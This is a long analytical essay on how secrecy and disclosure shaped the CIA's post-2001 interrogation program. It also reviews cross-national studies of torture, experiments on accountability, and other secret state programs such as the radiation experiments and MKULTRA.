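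The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that pressure from host governments or public revelations forced the CIA to move detainees out of every host country but one. By March 2006 the program was operating in a single country. Some of this pressure was unrelated to press coverage. According to *Rise and fall of CIA's overseas prisons traced in Senate report*, the Thai officials who had accepted the first prison in 2002 soon lost their posts to others, who demanded that it close within three weeks.

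Congress also passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which Bush signed on 30 December 2005. It barred cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody, wherever they were held. Government lawyers had argued that the existing ban on such treatment did not protect foreigners abroad. The act also confined military interrogators, though not the CIA, to the Army's field manual. Abu Ghraib is a much likelier cause of the act than Priest's story in the *Post*, because the Senate had approved the core of it by 90 votes to 9 on 5 October, four weeks before the story ran. The CIA suspended its techniques again, and in March 2006 its director proposed a reduced list of seven that left out the waterboard.

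### *Hamdan*, the president's speech and the last prisoner

On 29 June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, a case about the military commission trying a prisoner at Guantánamo, that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions covered the conflict with al-Qaida. Common Article 3 forbids cruel treatment and "outrages upon personal dignity", and violating it was a federal crime at the time. The acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel thought the ruling called into "real question" whether the CIA could keep using its interrogation techniques, and the agency did not use them for the next year.

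The justices had publicly answered a general question of law without reviewing the CIA's methods, and the secret program's lawyers could not ignore the answer. This is good evidence for the theory that secrecy lets an agency follow its own lawyers' reading of a norm until an outside body supplies another. The ruling itself may also have depended on publicity. Elizabeth Grimm Arsenault's two-part essay *(Un)Accountability for Torture*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, cites the law professor David Cole's view that such decisions became possible only after small advocacy groups had built political support for detainees' rights.

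Bush responded on 6 September 2006 by acknowledging the secret detentions and an "alternative set of procedures" for interrogation. He also announced the transfer of 14 prisoners to Guantánamo and asked Congress for a law on military commissions. The Senate passed the Military Commissions Act 22 days later, and Bush signed it on 17 October. It allowed the president to define by executive order what Common Article 3 permitted. The Senate Intelligence Committee's chronology shows that the Office of Legal Counsel interpreted the act as allowing the CIA to resume coercive interrogation. The chronology therefore does not support Arsenault's reading of the 2006 act, which is that Congress used it and the Detainee Treatment Act to strongly repudiate such interrogation.

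The transfer let the Red Cross interview the prisoners in October 2006, and all 14 gave similar accounts although the CIA had kept them apart. The CIA's acting general counsel, John Rizzo, told his superiors that what the men alleged "actually does not sound that far removed from the reality". In February 2007 the Red Cross concluded that some of the treatment the men described amounted to torture. Two months later Michael Hayden told the Senate committee that the Red Cross report contained "numerous false allegations".

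The program resumed on a small scale. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A list of the 28 detainees held by CIA's detention program* (2015) identifies two men whom the CIA held after the speech, only one of whom, Muhammad Rahim, was subjected to its techniques. By then the State Department knew the details of the techniques and had some influence over them. Its legal adviser, John Bellinger, disputed a draft legal opinion approving seven techniques, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice refused to agree to the accompanying executive order until the CIA gave up forced nudity. The president issued the order publicly on 20 July 2007, but the legal opinion, which listed the six remaining techniques, stayed classified. Interrogators began using the techniques on Rahim the next day and put him through eight long sessions of sleep deprivation, but he gave them no intelligence.

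The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the program had "effectively ended by 2006" because of press disclosures, reduced cooperation from other countries, and legal and oversight concerns. Saxby Chambliss, who opposed the inquiry, gave roughly the same date in the Congressional Record. In talking points from January 2006, the CIA warned that the program "could collapse of its own weight" unless the administration decided what to do with the prisoners. The committee's finding is accurate as a description, since one prisoner under six techniques is a remnant of what the CIA was doing in 2003, but it does not show how much each cause contributed.

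### The order of 2009 and the statute of 2015

In January 2009, President Obama issued an executive order that limited interrogators to the field manual but still let the CIA hold people for short, transitory periods. The order was a new president's decision rather than a direct response to a leak. But Obama had campaigned against the techniques in 2008, which he could hardly have done if they had stayed secret. His opponent, John McCain, had also condemned waterboarding, so the election was not a clear test of public opinion on the subject.

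Dianne Feinstein warned in her foreword to the Senate study that a future president could overturn the executive order with "the stroke of a pen". The release of the study's summary on 9 December 2014 gave her and McCain evidence to support a law, which would be more durable. PBS's *The CIA Torture Report* highlighted the case of Hassan Ghul, who "sang like a tweetie bird" in his first two days of CIA custody and supplied key intelligence about Osama bin Laden's courier. The CIA then kept him awake for 59 hours, until he hallucinated, and got nothing else useful from him. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 for McCain and Feinstein's amendment to write the field manual's limits into statute, and it became law that November.

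The 2014 release has the clearest link to a new rule of any of the disclosures. It could not stop the techniques, because the CIA had last used them seven years earlier. But it counts against the theory that publicizing a violation weakens the norm by inviting people to dispute it, since the law became stricter even though people did dispute the norm.

### What officials chose to reveal

Some disclosures came from the CIA itself. In April 2005, while the program was still classified, the deputy director of the Counterterrorism Center explained the agency's press strategy to a colleague: "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered". He worried that Congress would read hostile coverage and cut the agency's powers and budget. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that much of what the CIA then told reporters about the program was inaccurate.

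Daub, writing for PBS NewsHour, reported that after the CIA commented on a draft by the author Ronald Kessler, his revised text credited coercive interrogation with "a string of successes" and with stopping "dozens of plots." The CIA's records did not support the claim. The agency also advised the makers of *Zero Dark Thirty*, a film that linked harsh interrogation to the discovery of bin Laden.

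The 2014 release was also a contest of this kind. Bakir (2016), in *Political-intelligence elites, Strategic Political Communication and the press*, counted 107 items about the study in that year's *Washington Post*, 31 of them on the day of release, when journalists had to digest the summary, two sets of senators' views and the CIA's rebuttal all at once. Bakir argues that the way officials supply information can influence which demands for accountability the press makes, even without censorship. That may be so, but the officials accused in the study also deserved a chance to reply, and publishing the documents together was a fair way to give them one.

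Selective disclosure weakens the before-and-after test, because a leak that officials arrange to win support does not show what happens when they lose control of a secret. Bush's speech was partly this kind of disclosure, since he revealed the program to save it.

### Opinion and punishment

Public opinion did not turn against torture as the facts came out. In the second part of her essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Arsenault reports that in 2004 the Pew Research Center found that 43 percent of Americans thought torture was often or sometimes justified, while 53 percent thought it was rarely or never justified. By December 2011 the figures were 53 and 42 percent. A *Washington Post* poll in December 2014, the month of the Senate release, put them at 58 and 39 percent. In 2016 Pew asked whether torture was acceptable in some circumstances or in none, and the public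 split almost evenly.

Arsenault offers several explanations, including fatigue, politicians' language and partisanship. A majority for torture first appeared about six months into Obama's presidency, which suggests that supporting it had become a way to oppose him. We cannot know from polls what Americans would have thought had the program stayed hidden. But disclosure probably did not work by turning voters against the techniques, because Congress passed the 2015 statute soon after a majority had told pollsters that torture could be justified. Judges, foreign governments and a few determined senators seem to have mattered more than voters.

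Few people were punished. Military courts convicted eleven soldiers over Abu Ghraib. For the CIA, Common Dreams (2013) reported that a Justice Department investigation into deaths in custody had ended without charges, and that Obama had promised not to prosecute anyone for interrogations the government had sanctioned. Human Rights Watch maintains that the United States has failed in its duty under international law to prosecute torture and compensate victims. Exposure turned out to harm the officials much less than they had feared. They could not have known that when they destroyed the interrogation tapes, so the light punishment does not prove that their fear of exposure was weak at the time.

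### Leaders' intent, and Alberto Mora

Secrecy may have been incidental. Senior officials wanted the program, government lawyers approved it, and it was secret because nearly everything the CIA does is secret. Much of what happened fits this explanation. After the courts and the press had exposed the program, Bush defended it on television, obtained a law that let it continue and, in March 2008, vetoed a bill that would have ended it. The program formally ended two days after he left office. Under the same administration, soldiers also abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which was far less secret.

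The president's support stayed roughly constant from 2002 to 2008 while the program shrank almost to nothing, so something else must have changed. Reduced need may explain part of the decline, since fear of another attack faded and the CIA may have been capturing fewer of the people it wanted. But the program also lost host countries and was suspended after both *Hamdan* and the Detainee Treatment Act, and Bush and his advisers did not want these constraints.

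A military case tests the explanation more directly. On 2 December 2002 Rumsfeld approved a list of harsh techniques for Guantánamo, including stress positions, removal of clothing and the use of prisoners' fear of dogs. About two weeks later the head of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, whose agents worked at the base, told the Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, that interrogators were abusing a prisoner. Mora protested to the Defense Department's general counsel, William Haynes, without result. On 15 January 2003 he gave Haynes a draft memorandum describing the treatment as unlawful and warned that he would sign it that afternoon unless the techniques stopped. Rumsfeld suspended them the same day.

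A senior lawyer outside the original circle had found out about the program and was about to create a signed record. The leader was the same, and the public still did not know. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that secrecy was incidental, and it supports the theory that programs survive by excluding people who would object.

Rumsfeld appointed a working group to review interrogation methods, and its leaders had to follow a new opinion by John Yoo that dismissed most of the legal limits. They completed their report in April 2003, and Rumsfeld then approved 24 techniques, a milder list than the one he had suspended after Mora objected. They didn't tell Mora that the report was complete, and he found out only after the Abu Ghraib scandal.

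Timing may explain why the result was different in Colin Powell's case. Mora learned of the Guantánamo techniques within about two weeks of their approval. Powell didn't learn the details of the CIA's techniques for more than a year, by which time other officials had just reauthorized the program, and it continued. An objection is probably more effective before an institution has committed itself. Two cases are too few to establish this, and Mora also had the advantage of facts from Navy investigators at the base.

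### How far the sequence separates the three accounts

This sequence of events is hardest to reconcile with explanations that rely on a single cause. The CIA resumed its techniques ten months after the president's speech, which it would not have done if secrecy alone had sustained the violation. Leaders' wishes alone would not explain why Rumsfeld gave way to Mora or why the CIA gave up its prisons in Europe. The movement of prisoners from one exposed site to another shows that officials also sought secrecy for its own sake. Most plausibly, leaders decided to have a program and chose secrecy to protect it, which let them run it on a larger scale and with harsher methods than they could sustain once courts, allies and other departments knew.

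The inspector general's review, the Abu Ghraib photographs and the leaked memorandum all came within about two months of one another in 2004, so their timing cannot show how much effect each had. It also cannot show what would have happened if the CIA had announced its techniques in August 2002. The closest comparison is the *Post* story that December, which a frightened public largely ignored. Early openness might have stopped the program, but it might also have led Congress to approve it.

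## Statistical studies and experiments on hidden and observed conduct

The history of the CIA program allows a comparison of one agency at different times. Studies with larger samples can compare governments, police officers or committee members under close outside scrutiny with those under less scrutiny. In the studies of torture, however, secrecy distorts the data as well as the conduct.

The most detailed data come from the Ill-Treatment and Torture project, which the political scientists Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore began in 2007. It coded every public Amnesty International document from 1995 to 2005. In OpenGlobalRights' *Quantitative data in human rights*, one of the founders described all records of violations as a "biased undercount". If V is the true number of violations and p is again the chance of exposure, the number of reports is roughly

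R = pV

Suppose a closed country tortures 200 people a year and outsiders report 10% of the cases, or 20. The government then lets in inspectors, the share reported rises to 40%, and torture falls by half to 100 cases. Reports double to 40, so a researcher who took them at face value would conclude that openness had made torture worse.

### Countries that joined the CIA program

In *Partners in Crime* (2018), Averell Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink asked whether helping the CIA changed how governments treated people afterward. They compared 168 countries from 1992 to 2011. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, had listed 53 countries that helped the program. Schmidt and Sikkink counted 40 of these as participants because they had actively helped, for example by seizing suspects, hosting a prison or torturing prisoners for the CIA. The other 13 had only let CIA planes stop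 over.

They used difference-in-differences, which compares how participants' human rights records changed after they joined with how other countries' records changed over the same years. This removes the effects of lasting differences between countries and of changes that affect the whole world. They also controlled for population, wealth, internal conflict, terrorist attacks, trade with the United States, and US military aid, among other things. In 1998–2000, before the program began, participants and other countries had similar human rights records on average.

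The main outcome was an index from 0 to 8 that rates disappearances, torture, political imprisonment and extrajudicial killing from 0 to 2 each. Higher scores mean more respect for rights. Participants' scores fell by about 0.24 points relative to other countries. Schmidt and Sikkink then separated the 12 democratic participants from the 28 they classed as autocratic. The table gives their estimates with all controls included, and 95 percent intervals calculated from their standard errors. Negative numbers mean that respect for rights fell.

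| Measure | Autocratic partners | Democratic partners |
|---|---|---|
| All four practices (0 to 8) | −0.290 (−0.576 to −0.004) | −0.127 (−0.380 to 0.126) |
| Score adjusted for monitors' rising standards | −0.052 (−0.097 to −0.007) | −0.002 (−0.045 to 0.041) |
| Disappearances (0 to 2) | −0.144 (−0.262 to −0.026) | 0.038 (−0.093 to 0.169) |
| Political imprisonment (0 to 2) | −0.119 (−0.248 to 0.010) | −0.059 (−0.155 to 0.037) |

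Schmidt and Sikkink concluded that democratic institutions shielded the CIA's democratic partners, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that autocratic partners got worse. Only 12 participants were democracies, so the estimates for them are imprecise, and on two of the four measures the interval for democracies includes the estimate for autocracies. The contrast is clearest for disappearances, the practice most closely tied to secret detention. The "autocratic" group is also broad, covering every country without a high average democracy score, including Indonesia, Kenya and Thailand.

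To explain why cooperation might have had this effect, Schmidt and Sikkink favor "learning by doing", in which a partner's security service sees what the United States really tolerates and copies it. In 2007 Kenya suspected 85 refugees of terrorist links and sent them to Somalia, where they ended up in Ethiopian custody, and many of them were tortured. All three countries had earlier helped the CIA make people disappear. But the CIA also gave some partners money, skills and help against their opponents, and the war in Somalia might have led these governments to cooperate anyway.

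Either way, the CIA's partners knew of its example despite the secrecy. But the finding does not measure the effect of secrecy itself, because all 40 governments cooperated covertly and cannot be compared with any that did so openly.

Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban*, found no global decline in support for the norm against torture. Countries kept ratifying the UN Convention against Torture, and 26 of them formally objected after 2000 to other members' attempts to weaken their obligations, which few had done before. The number of countries with a standing invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 2 in 1999 to 94 in 2011. Average torture scores stayed roughly flat after 2000, but they rose among the CIA's active partners relative to other countries. This last comparison uses simple averages without the earlier article's controls, so the evidence on torture alone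 is weaker than the evidence on disappearances.

More reporting on the partners probably explains little of the rise. Schmidt and Sikkink checked this by looking at where the rise occurred. A Council of Europe inquiry drew attention to European governments in 2007, but except for Romania, the jump in scores in 2006 and 2007 came from countries outside Europe, such as Algeria, Yemen and Malaysia.

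They also read leaked American diplomatic cables, which are useful because they record what officials said in private. Governments resisted the United States most where their officials expected courts or voters to hold them responsible. In 2004 an Irish official warned that if a plane used Shannon airport on a trip that also included a prisoner transfer, government lawyers might have to conclude that Ireland itself was violating the torture conventions. The Dutch government's worry that prisoners its troops captured might end up at Guantánamo helped delay a deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. Other governments used the American example as an excuse. An EU official said in 2004 that Sudan had borrowed the American concept of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions.

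Fear of enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, since Poland, Romania and Lithuania hosted CIA prisons while subject to the European Court of Human Rights. Their governments may have expected the prisons to stay secret. A stopover at a civilian airport is harder to hide than a prison, so Irish officials had more reason to consider how courts might respond.

Rebecca Cordell examined the political consequences for governments whose part in the program was exposed. Left-of-center governments suffered more at the next election, especially in democracies. Cordell attributes this to voters' belief that such governments protect civil liberties better.

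### Torture that leaves no marks

The political scientist Darius Rejali has argued for two decades that observation changes how governments torture. In *Civic power and violence* (Rejali, 2004), he pointed out that people are less likely to complain about violence that leaves few marks, and often get no opportunity to. In *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy* (Harper's, 2008), he explained that a prisoner who alleges torture is not believable without marks, so the government can deny it and send him home. A dictator who wants to frighten the public may instead prefer visible wounds.

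Rejali traced the history of individual techniques across countries and found that the "clean" ones appeared first in democracies. In Democracy Now!'s *Torture and Democracy Scholar Darius Rejali*, he attributes this to high levels of public monitoring. The timing supports him. As Moore summarizes it in *Democratic Elections Deter Torture, Right?*, police in the United States, Britain and France developed such methods between 1920 and the middle of the century, as courts began to reject coerced confessions. Authoritarian governments followed after the Second World War, when a worldwide human rights movement was growing and their legitimacy and foreign aid began to depend on appearing to respect human rights. One weakness of this evidence is that clean torture leaves fewer traces, so historians may have missed more of it in early dictatorships, which had no free press or independent courts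 to record it.

In *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*, Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018) used Amnesty International's torture allegations to test a related idea. They reasoned that voters often feel threatened by the people whom governments torture, so leaders have little reason to hide the abuse from voters. They expected leaders who face powerful courts to have more reason to hide it, because judges protect unpopular minorities. Consistent with this reasoning, contested elections were associated with more scarring torture, while powerful courts were associated with more torture that leaves no scars.

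Their statistical model is meant to correct for undercounting by jointly estimating how much torture occurs and how likely Amnesty is to learn of it, with that likelihood varying by country and year. This is better than treating allegations as a complete count. However, nobody observes the true number, so separating the two estimates depends on assumptions about which features of a country affect torture and which affect reporting. Clean torture is also designed to be harder to detect, and a country with strong courts may simply have more lawyers who notice it.

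Moore had expected elections to make no difference. Discussing an earlier version of the work, he said he had "not yet fully accepted" that elections were associated with more scarring torture, although he and Conrad had tried many control variables to make the result disappear. A survey experiment during the 2012 American elections gave some support to the underlying idea about voters. Researchers showed half the respondents a list of judges, police officers, soldiers and immigration officials, and 23 percent thought at least one of these should be allowed to whip a detainee during interrogation. When the list also included intelligence agencies, the figure was 29 percent. The increase is small and the experiment covers only one country, but it suggests that some voters make an exception for intelligence agencies.

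Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* reports that countries with effective courts are less likely to commit such abuses, though those courts also encourage officials to hide the abuses that still occur. Rejali finds the shift to clean methods hopeful because it means leaders still know that people are watching.

The CIA's methods fit Rejali's pattern only partly. Waterboarding, sleep deprivation and forced standing leave few marks, but no outside inspector could visit the CIA's prisons during the interrogations. The agency may have expected prisoners to reach a court or the Red Cross eventually, or it may have taken the methods from a military school that could not injure its own trainees. The agency also needed methods that its lawyers could argue did not cause severe pain.

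*The Persistence of Torture* (D'Ambruoso, 2016) examines the Philippine-American War, the early CIA and the war on terror, and concludes that the norm against torture is vague in a way that helps violators. Nobody can specify the hour at which forced standing becomes torture, so officials can describe their methods as something milder. Some officials also think harsh methods must work because the norm forbids them. Together, these effects tend to lead such officials to choose methods that seem harsh enough to succeed and mild enough to defend. On this account, the CIA would have used much the same techniques even if its officers had been certain that nobody would ever see the prisoners.

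### Unofficial detention

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley studied 16 countries over about 30 years to find out which measures prevent torture. They scored the amount of torture and compared it with four kinds of protection: rules for detention, prosecution of torturers, visits by monitoring bodies, and bodies that handle complaints. Carver reports in *Detention safeguards* that practices in the first hours and days after arrest, such as holding people only in official places, notifying their families and letting them see a lawyer, mattered most after allowing for democracy, economic development and conflict. Monitoring and prosecution also helped, but less. Complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect.

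Ending unofficial detention was one of the most important measures. In Kyrgyzstan, police got around both the safeguards and a monitoring body by delaying official custody and not telling the person's family. In Britain, a 1984 law gave suspects free legal advice in police stations and required officers to record interviews. Carver calls the law the decisive step in almost eliminating torture from the criminal justice system. Turkey improved dramatically from 1999, when it hoped to join the European Union, but got worse again after officials began to neglect the safeguards.

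Carver also found that torture often persists because governments have made exceptions for national security or counterterrorism. This finding makes the study more relevant to the CIA program, even though the study focuses on ordinary policing. The CIA held people in unacknowledged places without lawyers or notice to their families, which removed the protections that Carver and Handley found most effective.

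The ranking of measures is less certain than the finding that detention practice matters. Petersen, in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, objects that Carver and Handley correlated each factor with torture but did not analyze how the factors work together. For example, requiring police to notify a family may achieve little unless the family can then reach a lawyer and the lawyer can reach a judge. Carver and Handley also excluded ill-treatment short of torture. The Association for the Prevention of Torture adds that only two of the countries they studied had a working national monitoring body of the kind required by the optional protocol to the UN torture convention, and only for part of the period. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how well those bodies work.

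Evidence from Mexico supports the emphasis on procedure. *Torture as a Method of Criminal Prosecution* uses a survey of prisoners and the timing of justice reforms to estimate how new criminal procedures affected torture. The reforms reduced it. Democratization had also reduced it, but the drug war and the use of the military in policing reversed that decline. Prisoners can describe treatment that no outside monitor saw, so the survey partly avoids the undercounting problem, but it cannot include people who died or were never sent to prison.

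Timing is one plausible reason why notifying a detainee's family restrains interrogators when a complaints office does not. A lawyer who arrives on the first day can interrupt the abuse, while a complaints office usually hears of it later and may only be able to recommend a remedy. The CIA's inspector general was in a similar position.

### Experiments on accountability and cameras

Researchers comparing countries cannot assign secrecy at random, but experimenters can vary whether people expect someone to examine their conduct. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of the psychological research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that expecting scrutiny improves judgment only under particular conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares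 how they reached their decision and whose views they do not know. They tend to shift toward what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and they mostly look for justifications if they have already committed themselves.

The experimental findings fit the record of the interrogations in two ways. CIA interrogators had to explain themselves to managers whose views they knew, and Alberto Mora's early objection at the Defense Department had more effect than Colin Powell's late discovery of the CIA's methods. But most of the experiments had students make minor decisions, and participants usually risked nothing worse than embarrassment.

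A trial in Washington, DC tested whether observation changes the conduct of people with the power to use force. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned some of 2,224 police officers to wear body cameras, and reported in 2019 that the cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force and on civilian complaints. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better-behaved officers had volunteered for cameras.

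Observation could still affect police conduct despite this result. Officers with and without cameras worked together, so the cameras may have influenced both groups. Bystanders could already film the police. The force data came from officers' own reports, and officers who knew they were being recorded may have reported force they would otherwise have left out, which would hide a real decline.

An earlier trial in the small city of Rialto, California, had found that officers used about half as much force on shifts when they wore cameras. Barak Ariel and colleagues tried to explain such differences in 2016 by reanalyzing ten trials. Compared with shifts without cameras, force was 37 percent lower where officers followed the rules on recording and 71 percent higher where they chose when to record. The researchers did not randomly assign compliance with the rules, so departments that followed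 them may have differed in other ways. Still, the contrast is relevant to the CIA, which controlled its own interrogation tapes.

### When publicity discourages dissent

Observation can also restrain people who might have objected. Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran tested this in Vietnam's National Assembly for *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012). They randomly chose 144 delegates, and an online newspaper published profiles of them with transcripts of their questions to ministers and measures of their performance. On average the publicity made no difference. But delegates from provinces with high internet use, where more people could read the profiles, participated less in sessions and were less likely to return to the assembly. In a one-party state, the party has the most power over a delegate, so publicity made criticizing the government riskier. The effect appeared only when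 the analysis took internet use into account, which makes it less certain than an overall difference between profiled and unprofiled delegates would have been.

The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee taped its meetings, and members believed staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software to analyze the discussions and compared members with more and less experience, on the theory that newer members had more reason to worry about their reputations. After the change, newer members came better prepared but also conformed more. Using a measure of influence, the researchers found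 evidence that the benefit of preparation outweighed the harm of conformity.

The Fed committee's members knew that outsiders would eventually read their reasoning but could not interrupt their meetings. A secret program could create a similar expectation by keeping full records for later release. The Fed evidence suggests that officials would then prepare more carefully but speak less frankly. It does not show that they would refuse an unlawful order, because the committee's discussions did not involve such orders.

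### How far these samples are from a compartmented program

Most of these studies vary p, the chance of detection, in the model of an official who weighs B against pC + M. Their results differ largely because C, the penalty, differs too. A judge who can exclude a confession gives police a reason to stop beating suspects, but also a reason to switch to methods the judge cannot detect. Where a ruling party can punish dissent, publicity protects the party. An observer with no power over the people observed may not change their behavior. Outside observation therefore restrains abuse most reliably when the observer can recognize the abuse, can penalize it and is not on the abuser's side.

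The body-camera trials cover only a narrow range of p, the chance of discovery. A police officer in Washington works in public, with witnesses, radio records and a suspect who will usually see a lawyer. Adding a camera might raise p from 0.6 to 0.8, for example. Moving a prisoner from a police station to a secret site might lower it from 0.6 to 0.05, but no experiment has tested this. Carver and Handley's evidence on unofficial detention comes closest, but Kyrgyz police officers who delay registering a suspect still work in a town where the suspect's family can search for them.

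The people also differ. Yokum and colleagues assigned cameras to officers a city had hired for general police work. The selected staff of a compartmented program may have a lower M, so the threat of exposure could matter more to them. But staff who believe the methods are lawful might behave the same way with or without a camera.

Pozen's point about secrets that never come out also applies to the cross-national data. If a program is never discovered, researchers will record the years it ran as free of its abuses. Schmidt and Sikkink could study the CIA's partners only because journalists, courts and investigators had spent a decade identifying them.

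## Comparison with other secret state programs

The CIA interrogation program is a single case, so what looks like an effect of secrecy might come from the CIA's culture or from the fear that followed September 11. Four other programs, run by different agencies in different periods, help distinguish these explanations.

Between 1944 and 1974, US agencies sponsored several thousand experiments that exposed people to radiation. In the most notorious, doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium. In MKULTRA, a CIA research program on controlling human behavior, officers arranged for people to be given LSD without their knowledge. After September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, collected Americans' phone and internet records in bulk. Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian Soviet organization, developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty. The table also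 includes stealth aircraft, a secret American program with no known violation on the same scale.

| Program | Norm at stake | Who did not know | Why officials kept it secret | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation experiments, 1944–1974 | Consent to medical experiments | Many subjects; the public, in the secret cases | Weapons security; fear of lawsuits and bad publicity | Newspaper investigation in 1993, then declassification | Apology, settlements, proposed rules for classified research |
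| MKULTRA, 1953–1964 | Consent to medical experiments | Subjects, Congress, most of the CIA | Soviet drug research; fear of public reaction | Internal inspection in 1963; public inquiries from 1975 | End of unwitting tests; consent rules in 1976 |
| NSA bulk surveillance, 2001–2015 | Court approval for domestic surveillance | Most Justice Department lawyers, most of Congress, the public | Hiding methods from terrorists | Press report in 2005; leak in 2013 | Congress legalized some parts and ended others |
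| Biopreparat, 1970s–1992 | Ban on biological weapons | Foreign governments, much of the Soviet government | Hiding weapons and a treaty violation | Defections in 1989 and 1992 | Russian admission; incomplete inspections |
| Stealth aircraft, from 1977 | None comparable | The public, most of Congress | Hiding designs from enemy air defenses | Official announcements in 1980 and 1988 | Annual reports to Congress on secret military programs |

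### Security and embarrassment in the radiation experiments

The *ACHRE Report*, published in October 1995 by President Bill Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, gives the fullest account of why officials hid some of the radiation experiments. In December 1946 a medical officer of the wartime atomic bomb project recommended declassifying a paper on two of the plutonium patients, because it revealed nothing that the secrecy rules protected. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over weeks later and reversed the decision. Its declassification officer feared a "devastating lawsuit" and thought the paper's cold scientific manner would have a bad effect on the public.

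On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood made this reasoning a general instruction in a memo. He told officials to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", the Deseret News reported in *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994). According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the declassification staff at first applied the term "human experiment" even to routine checks on plant workers.

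One way to tell whether secrecy protects security or prevents embarrassment is to ask whether officials would still need to hide a program if the public fully approved of it. They would still need to hide the shape of a stealth bomber, because an enemy could use it to improve its radar, but they would have had no reason to hide the plutonium injections. The answer can differ for parts of the same program. For example, the CIA might still have had to hide where its prisons were, but not its legal case for waterboarding.

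The AEC even used the norm of consent to decide what to conceal. In two 1947 letters, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that future experiments offer patients some hope of benefit and, by November, that researchers obtain "informed consent in writing". Officials could declassify an old experiment only if it met the same conditions. Seventeen of the 18 plutonium injections came before the letters and met neither condition, so the public could not read the main report on them until 1971, although safety rules for handling plutonium relied on its data. This only partly fits the account in which violators choose secrecy, because the AEC's leaders had inherited most of the injections and were trying to prevent similar experiments while hiding the old ones.

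AEC officials made prevention harder by circulating the new rules very little, even among the agency's own researchers. In 1953 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson adopted the Nuremberg Code, principles for human experiments that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, in a Top Secret memorandum. The Army issued an unclassified version that June, but the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that agencies generally did not take effective measures to carry out their consent rules. Secrecy can therefore weaken a norm even when it hides no violation, because staff cannot internalize a rule they have never seen.

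Publishing research openly did not guarantee that its subjects had consented. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that agencies rarely classified research on human subjects after about 1950, and researchers published many of the experiments in medical journals. Most of the roughly 4,000 experiments in the committee's database used small doses that probably harmed nobody. But in some, researchers gave children radioactive iodine that offered them no medical benefit, exposing about 500 people to more than minimal risk. Journal readers who shared the researchers' view of consent would have had little reason to object.

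Executive orders have limited classification to national security since 1951, but the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials kept withholding information for public relations reasons. They told participants in some unclassified discussions to keep the contents from the press, and used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants for research on nuclear fallout. The committee judged, in a passage quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation.

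Clinton apologized to the subjects, and his administration's *Building Public Trust* reports settlements with the families of 16 of the plutonium patients. The White House's *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997) told agencies to propose rules that would forbid secret research without consent and put an outsider with a security clearance on every review board. Any board member who opposed a project could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the White House science office. The CIA's doctors and interrogators had no comparable way to appeal above their managers. Agencies would also have to report how many secret human experiments they ran, so that the White House could publish the totals without revealing what the experiments were.

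### MKULTRA and the missing files

The CIA hid MKULTRA for reasons of both security and embarrassment. Its officers had reports that the Soviet Union was trying to produce large amounts of LSD, and they feared what an enemy could do with it. But the agency's inspector general, whose job was to check its conduct, also wrote in a 1957 survey that it must "conceal these activities from the American public in general", because exposure of its "unethical and illicit activities" would cause serious political trouble. *Kennedy Committee Interest in IG Surveys of OTS*, a later CIA memorandum that quotes this passage, notes that the survey did not recommend stopping the experiments.

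According to records published in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), undercover narcotics officers invited people they had met in bars to an apartment and put drugs in their food or drink. Nobody medically screened the subjects, and no qualified observer was present. Nobody sought approval from Congress or the rest of the executive branch for these tests, which were the program's most controversial.

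The dangers became clear early, when an Army scientist, Frank Olson, fell to his death from a New York hotel window in November 1953, little more than a week after a CIA officer had secretly given him LSD. The CIA's general counsel called the failure to take precautions "culpable negligence". The director sent critical letters to the officers responsible, but his deputy ordered that they be told the letters were not reprimands. The CIA continued its tests on unwitting people until 1963.

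Secrecy also affected who bore the risk. Richard Helms, then head of CIA operations, rejected a proposal to stop the tests in the United States and continue them abroad, because too many foreigners had learned of the agency's role in earlier tests there. Yet officers had arranged medical examinations for some of the foreign subjects but not for any of the Americans.

An insider ended the tests. In the spring of 1963 John Vance, a member of the inspector general's staff, learned of them during a wider inspection. Helms briefed the CIA's director, John McCone, then reported that McCone had not objected and concluded that testing would continue. It stopped only after the inspector general wrote a report, of which there was a single copy, recommending that it end. Helms pressed to resume, but McCone would not explicitly order it. Alberto Mora's draft memorandum had a similar effect at the Defense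 Department in 2003. In both cases a written objection made it harder for a leader to let the practice continue without taking responsibility for it.

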